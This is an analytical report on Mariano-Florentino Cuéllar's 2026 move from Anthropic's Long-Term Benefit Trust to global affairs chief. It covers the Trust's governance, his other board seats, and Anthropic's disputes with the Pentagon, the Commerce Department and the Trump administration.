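Earlier trustees' departures had raised fewer questions. Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation research institute, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has since joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, where he again oversees an AI company from outside its management.

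There is a reasonable defence of the move. Cuéllar was a trustee for only half a year and had no power to act alone. His new job is in government relations, not in the testing or release of models, and gives him no vote on the Trust. Someone who had been responsible for guarding a company's public purpose is also a reasonable choice if the company wants its executives to take that purpose seriously. He gave up two prestigious posts to take the job, which makes it less likely that he joined the Trust in January as a route to it.

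The defence is fairly persuasive about Cuéllar himself, but Anthropic still needs a rule. A published waiting period would be a small burden on the company and would protect later trustees from the same suspicion.

His departure also left the Trust short-handed, with three members from August to October, while the company amended its certificate of incorporation and prepared to sell shares to the public. Stubbs filled a seat that had been empty for longer. Cuéllar's was still vacant in late October, less than a month before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

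### Is the Trust strong enough for this to matter?

People doubted the Trust's power before Cuéllar left it. In July, The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reported that sceptics didn't believe such structures constrain companies much in practice. They had OpenAI in mind, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Supporters of the Trust thought that trustees without a financial stake were a meaningful check, and that having someone as prominent as Bernanke among them made them harder to ignore.

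If the supporters are right, the Trust's strength comes partly from its members' reputations. Cuéllar brought a judge's reputation for independence, but trustees lose some of the protection such a reputation gives them if the public starts to see the Trust as a place where Anthropic finds executives.

The Trust's legal position was also less secure than its voting rights suggest, because under the 2023 design a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the required supermajority grows over time, as the company learns from experience and its technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic defended the override as a way to correct an experiment that might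 go wrong. The override could also make trustees hesitate to do anything that most stockholders would strongly oppose.

Outsiders couldn't judge how likely that was. In early October, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A voting agreement that might limit which directors the trustees can choose wasn't public either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, made nearly the opposite complaint later that month, that the Trust had enormous influence over the company under undisclosed rules. Both criticisms could be right, because a body can have great formal power and still be easy to overrule. Only the documents would show which description fits better.

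Anthropic disclosed more when it filed to go public on 26 October. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and can elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't. One of the Trust's four directors has a special status, and the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's candidate for that seat and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, to whom Cuéllar reports, sits on the committee.

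In a dispute, then, the trustees can be sure of only three of the seven seats. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026) meant in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. His claim is a little too strong, because blocking a candidate for one seat is not the same as choosing someone else. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, also thought the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Cuéllar fits that description. He knew a great deal about institutions and the law, but neither he nor the other trustees of 2026 specialized in making AI systems safe.

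The structure still gives the trustees a lot of discretion, so much depends on who they are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the selection of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports his view that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. A trustee's later job with the company raises a similar doubt, though Frazier wasn't talking about Cuéllar.

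### His other board seats

Cuéllar held at least three other board seats in 2026 that could overlap with Anthropic's interests. He chaired the Hewlett Foundation and sat on the boards of Inflection AI and LawZero. Anthropic's August announcement listed many of his other positions but none of these three.

It is unclear whether he has given up any of the three. Stanford Law School's profile of him still lists them all. The profile is partly outdated, but it links to news of his appointment at Anthropic, so it has been updated since he changed jobs.

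Inflection raises the most serious conflict. The Stanford profile suggests that he was on its board while he was an Anthropic trustee. Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of its own management and investors, which doesn't rule out ties to a competitor. The law is stricter about officers. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two large competitors, although it exempts companies whose competing sales are small. Inflection has been a much smaller business since Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in 2024, so the exemption might apply, but he could hardly advise both companies freely even if it did.

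LawZero is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a reviewer of the California report. It doesn't compete with Anthropic for customers, but its researchers may want stricter AI rules than the company does, and Cuéllar now has to argue for the company's position.

His post at Hewlett is the best documented of the three, because Anthropic and Social Science Space both described him as the foundation's chair in January. If he is still the chair, he could usually do both jobs without difficulty, but he would need to stay out of decisions on grants to groups that study or campaign on AI policy, because some of them will be trying to influence the same governments as he is.

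## Why he was described as a consensus builder who could deal with the Trump administration

### Where the phrase came from

The description of Cuéllar as a "consensus builder" comes from Anthropic. On 4 August 2026 an unnamed spokesperson told Dastin that the company had chosen a consensus builder with wide experience of government and expertise in AI. Dastin paraphrased the remark, so the exact words may be his.

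In his next sentence, which he didn't attribute to anyone, Dastin wrote that Cuéllar, a former Obama aide, had the task of finding common ground with Donald Trump's administration. That is a fair description of the job, but the spokesperson isn't on record as saying that Cuéllar was especially well suited to dealing with Trump's officials.

Anthropic did not use the phrase or mention Trump in its own announcement. The company said Cuéllar would look for "common cause with heads of state and policy leaders", which covers every government it deals with. It noted that his nuclear task force was bipartisan and that he had worked in three presidential administrations, but not that all three were Democratic.

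Reuters' *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026), the Spanish version of Dastin's article, still credited the spokesperson. A day later, the Indian magazine Business Today dropped the attribution in *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* (2026), writing that Cuéllar's experience made him "seem like a consensus builder who can bring different groups together". The article cited Reuters for his duties but didn't mention the spokesperson, so readers could easily take the phrase for a journalist's judgment, although it came from a single statement by his employer. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026) left out the phrase and called him "a veteran policy hand".

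### People who know him

Dastin quoted one person from outside the company, Oren Cass. Cass worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and later founded American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours tariffs and stronger protection for workers. Vice President JD Vance and others in the administration support those ideas, so Cass knows part of the administration well. He told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions and eager to find the root of any disagreement. Cass expected this to lead to "good deliberative policymaking with the administration".

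Cass is also a friend. The two met several years ago and began holding bipartisan lunch discussions, which is some evidence that Cuéllar seeks out conservatives when no job requires it. But Cass was predicting only how Cuéllar would behave, and a deal would also require Trump's officials to want one.

Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice for all of Cuéllar's time on the California Supreme Court, told the Daily Journal that in difficult cases he was "a problem solver and a peace maker" who could "bring down the temperature in the room". She was appointed chief justice by a Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and had been on the other side from Cuéllar in both *Hassell* and *United Auburn*, so she knew how he treated people who disagreed with him. A dispute with a government department in the middle of a lawsuit is much harder to calm than one between judges, though.

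*Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026), a long profile published in September by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, presented him as a global diplomat for AI, not as someone with special access to Republicans. It included a photograph of him at Passing the Baton, an event that the US Institute of Peace held six days before Trump's inauguration in 2025. Outgoing and incoming national security officials traditionally appear there together, so he at least attended an event where he could have met members of the incoming administration.

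No prominent critic seems to have attacked the appointment or Cuéllar by name, perhaps only because few people in Trump's circle had formed a view of him. Anthropic declined to make him available to Dastin for an interview, so he didn't have to explain how he would approach the administration.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms for military use of Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. It later wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

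The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with data the government may legally collect or buy. Both positions are defensible. An elected government should decide how to defend the country, but a company can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

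Besides looking for another supplier, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. This restricted military use of the company's technology and put pressure on defence contractors that used Claude. Congress had written the underlying laws mainly to counter sabotage and spying by foreign adversaries, so using them against an American company over contract terms was extraordinary. Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

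Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It argued, among other things, that the government was punishing it for its views. Later in March, Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while it considered the case.

Better negotiation might have helped at the start. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and said that it contained similar limits. If that is right, wording and distrust mattered as well as principle. But by the time Cuéllar arrived, the dispute had been in court for five months. Only the company's leaders, not Cuéllar, could give the Pentagon what it had asked for, which was Anthropic's consent to every lawful use.

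### The June export order

The dispute over foreign access moved much faster. In April, according to the Daily Journal, Anthropic announced that a version of Claude called Mythos had found security weaknesses in major websites and operating systems. An attacker could use the same ability. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

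Export controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to customers abroad. Anthropic took both models offline, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Two days later its senior technical staff were in Washington to meet White House officials, according to Reuters' *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports* (2026). The administration lifted the order on 1 July, after the company agreed to security commitments.

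Politics was only part of this. Business Today noted that the government took similar steps when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, so officials were worried about powerful models in general. Personality differences between the company and the administration made the clash worse, according to Curi (2026) in the Axios article *Lutnick*.

The table shows how far each matter had got when Cuéllar was appointed and a month later.

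| Government action | On 4 August | In early September |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation challenged in San Francisco | Before Judge Lin | Struck down |
| Pentagon designation under a separate law | Before the appeals court in Washington | Still before that court |
| Commerce Department's export order | Lifted five weeks earlier | No longer in force |

Anthropic had therefore settled one dispute before it hired him and left the other to judges. The remaining work for a consensus builder was to prevent new disputes, which would take longer.

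### Would his politics help or hurt?

Cuéllar had often worked with Republicans, including on the 2009 tobacco law and the nuclear task force, but none of this work required him to reach a deal with Trump's appointees.

Cuéllar's service under Obama and Biden is an obvious handicap in dealing with the Trump administration. His early work on immigration is probably further from Trump's views than anything he has written about AI.

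Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 September that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". The reporters didn't attribute the remark to a named official, and it was about the staff in general. But Cuéllar, a Democrat from California who had advised Biden's government, fits the description quite well. Anthropic had also hired Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, to run its national security policy. The White House would have seen Cuéllar's appointment as another hire of the same kind.

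Anthropic could have chosen a Republican, as Meta did shortly before Trump's second inauguration when it put Joel Kaplan, a former aide to George W. Bush, in charge of global affairs. OpenAI gave its similar job to Chris Lehane, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and still got on reasonably well with Trump's administration. It seems a company can overcome an executive's Democratic past if it broadly wants what the president wants. Anthropic's difficulty was that it often disagreed with him on military use, the speed of AI development and state regulation.

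The company had other ways to reach Republicans. In August 2025 it had set up a national security advisory council whose eleven founding members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri (Anthropic, 2025). Chris Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House, was on Anthropic's board. Anthropic therefore didn't need Cuéllar to supply all its Republican contacts, which makes its choice easier to understand and makes it less likely that he was hired mainly for his influence with Trump.

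Cuéllar's work on California's AI rules conflicts more clearly with the administration's policy. The administration wants to override state laws like SB 53, and he co-led the report behind that law. A follow-up that Carnegie published in November, after he had begun representing Anthropic, continued to associate him with state regulation. But Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53, so any other policy chief would have had to defend the same position. He can at least explain from experience what a federal law would need to include to replace SB 53.

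He may also find allies among Republicans outside the White House. Nearly every senator voted in 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a bipartisan concern. That could help him more in Congress than with the president, who directs the federal departments.

### The seat on Harvard's governing board

Cuéllar's seat on the Harvard Corporation was the post most likely to annoy Trump. He joined on 1 July 2019, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Corporation Barakett and Cuéllar*. On 21 April 2025 Harvard sued the federal government over a freeze that threatened at least $2.2 billion in research grants. A list of members that Harvard published before July 2025 includes him.

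Harvard replaced two fellows, Shirley Tilghman and Theodore Wells, in July 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *News In Brief* (2025). Harvard Gazette's *Two new Corporation members* (2026) reports that Kenneth Chenault, Karen Gordon Mills and Biddy Martin left in 2026. Cuéllar wasn't among these five, so he was on the board when Harvard sued the Trump administration, and almost certainly still on it when he joined Anthropic. The conflict was still going in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Harvard President to Stay on Indefinitely Amid Trump Clash* (2025) described the university as facing off against Trump.

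Because the Corporation controls Harvard's money, its members were almost certainly involved in the decision to sue over billions of dollars. It isn't public whether they held a formal vote or how Cuéllar voted. He has helped lead two institutions that sued the Trump administration on free-speech grounds. Harvard argued that the freeze violated the First Amendment, and Anthropic made a similar argument about the Pentagon's designation.

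The board's senior member, Penny Pritzker, adds another Democratic connection, as the former Obama cabinet member who chaired Carnegie's board when it hired him.

Anthropic's announcement mentioned a National Academies committee but not his Harvard seat. Anthropic may have left the seat out to avoid trouble, or simply because the list was long. The seat may have hurt his standing with the administration, but no administration official seems to have publicly complained about it.

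His seat on Harvard's board may even have given him useful experience. In May 2025 the government revoked Harvard's permission to enrol international students, and a judge halted the move the next day. A board member at the time would have learned how quickly this administration can turn a dispute over one subject into a threat to another, and that the courts could stop it, at least for a while. Few other candidates for the job could have had that experience.

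### From the August ruling to Lutnick's endorsement

Anthropic's first big success after Cuéllar's appointment came from its lawyers. In late August, a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. Cuéllar had been in his job for less than four weeks, and the arguments in the case long predated his arrival. The victory also came from a judge overruling the Pentagon, not from consensus, and the Pentagon's other designation was still before the appeals court in Washington.

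The change at the Commerce Department was more like a reconciliation. In an interview on 1 September, Mike Allen of Axios asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

Curi credited much of the repair to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. During the export dispute, Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 3 July, Axios reported on Brown's part in restoring the models, a month before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, so the most important work was finished before Cuéllar joined the management.

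Brown continued to represent the company publicly in this relationship. On 2 September Lutnick introduced him to ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, in North Carolina. The event involved both foreign governments and the American one, so it was close to the centre of Cuéllar's new job. At the meeting, Brown praised a post by Trump about the benefits of data centres and highlighted Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity bills.

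Lutnick explained his trust in Anthropic by saying it had complied. The company had accepted security commitments to get its models back, and it supported the president on data centres, which it could do without giving up its main positions. It has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. These are sensible ways to improve a relationship, but they don't require anyone to change their mind about military use or the risks of AI. Lutnick could speak only for his own department, and his trust didn't bind the Pentagon or the president's political advisers.

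### The September attacks and the dinner with Trump

Three weeks later, some of Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic again. An outside political adviser to Trump had written a memo against effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and the memo was circulating among White House staff. The adviser placed Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and also named Daniela Amodei, Cuéllar's boss. Both Amodeis have denied belonging to the movement.

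Other AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had also called for slower development, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei because of his politics and his warnings about AI. Cuéllar was a useful hire in that respect because he had made his career in courts, universities and foreign policy, not in effective altruism. However, a source close to the administration complained to Axios about Amodei's "globalist approach to innovation". Cuéllar, a chief global affairs officer who used to run an institute for international peace, is unlikely to win over someone with that complaint.

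Despite the attacks, Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday 27 September. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to the Washington Post account quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). White House officials had advised against such a meeting months earlier, and one of them told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

The dinner with Trump improved Amodei's access, but it is harder to call it an agreement. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls for a slowdown and had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted. Two days after the dinner, Amodei and other AI executives met Trump at the White House and stood beside him at a press briefing.

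### Cuéllar's part in these events

Published accounts of the ruling, Lutnick's endorsement and the dinner feature Brown and Amodei, and don't seem to give Cuéllar any role. This is weak evidence that he did nothing, because government relations mostly happen in private and a new executive might reasonably let colleagues with existing contacts continue to lead. Cuéllar's office would be a natural place to arrange the dinner and prepare Amodei for it, but nobody has reported that he did that work.

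His job may also have been less about dealing with the Trump administration than Dastin's article suggested. He works from San Francisco, while the urgent talks in June took place in Washington, and Pho's profile in late September focused on the international side of his role. Anthropic has other senior people doing the same work. It moved its former general counsel to a position coordinating with foreign governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*.

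"Consensus builder" is a reasonable description of how Cuéllar worked in his earlier posts, but as a prediction about this administration it is so far untested. Relations with the Commerce Department began to improve without him, so that improvement doesn't support the prediction. The memo was aimed at the Amodeis and a movement he had never led, so it isn't fair evidence against the prediction either. A better test would be whether he helps to settle a new dispute before it reaches a court, or whether Anthropic and the White House both support a federal AI bill.

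Anthropic is already preparing for the next president. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that the company was hiring someone to lead a programme to brief candidates in the 2028 election. It wants to reach "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties". The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections a month later have made Cuéllar's political background more useful. From January, Anthropic will need support from a more Democratic Congress while Trump still controls the departments that penalised it.
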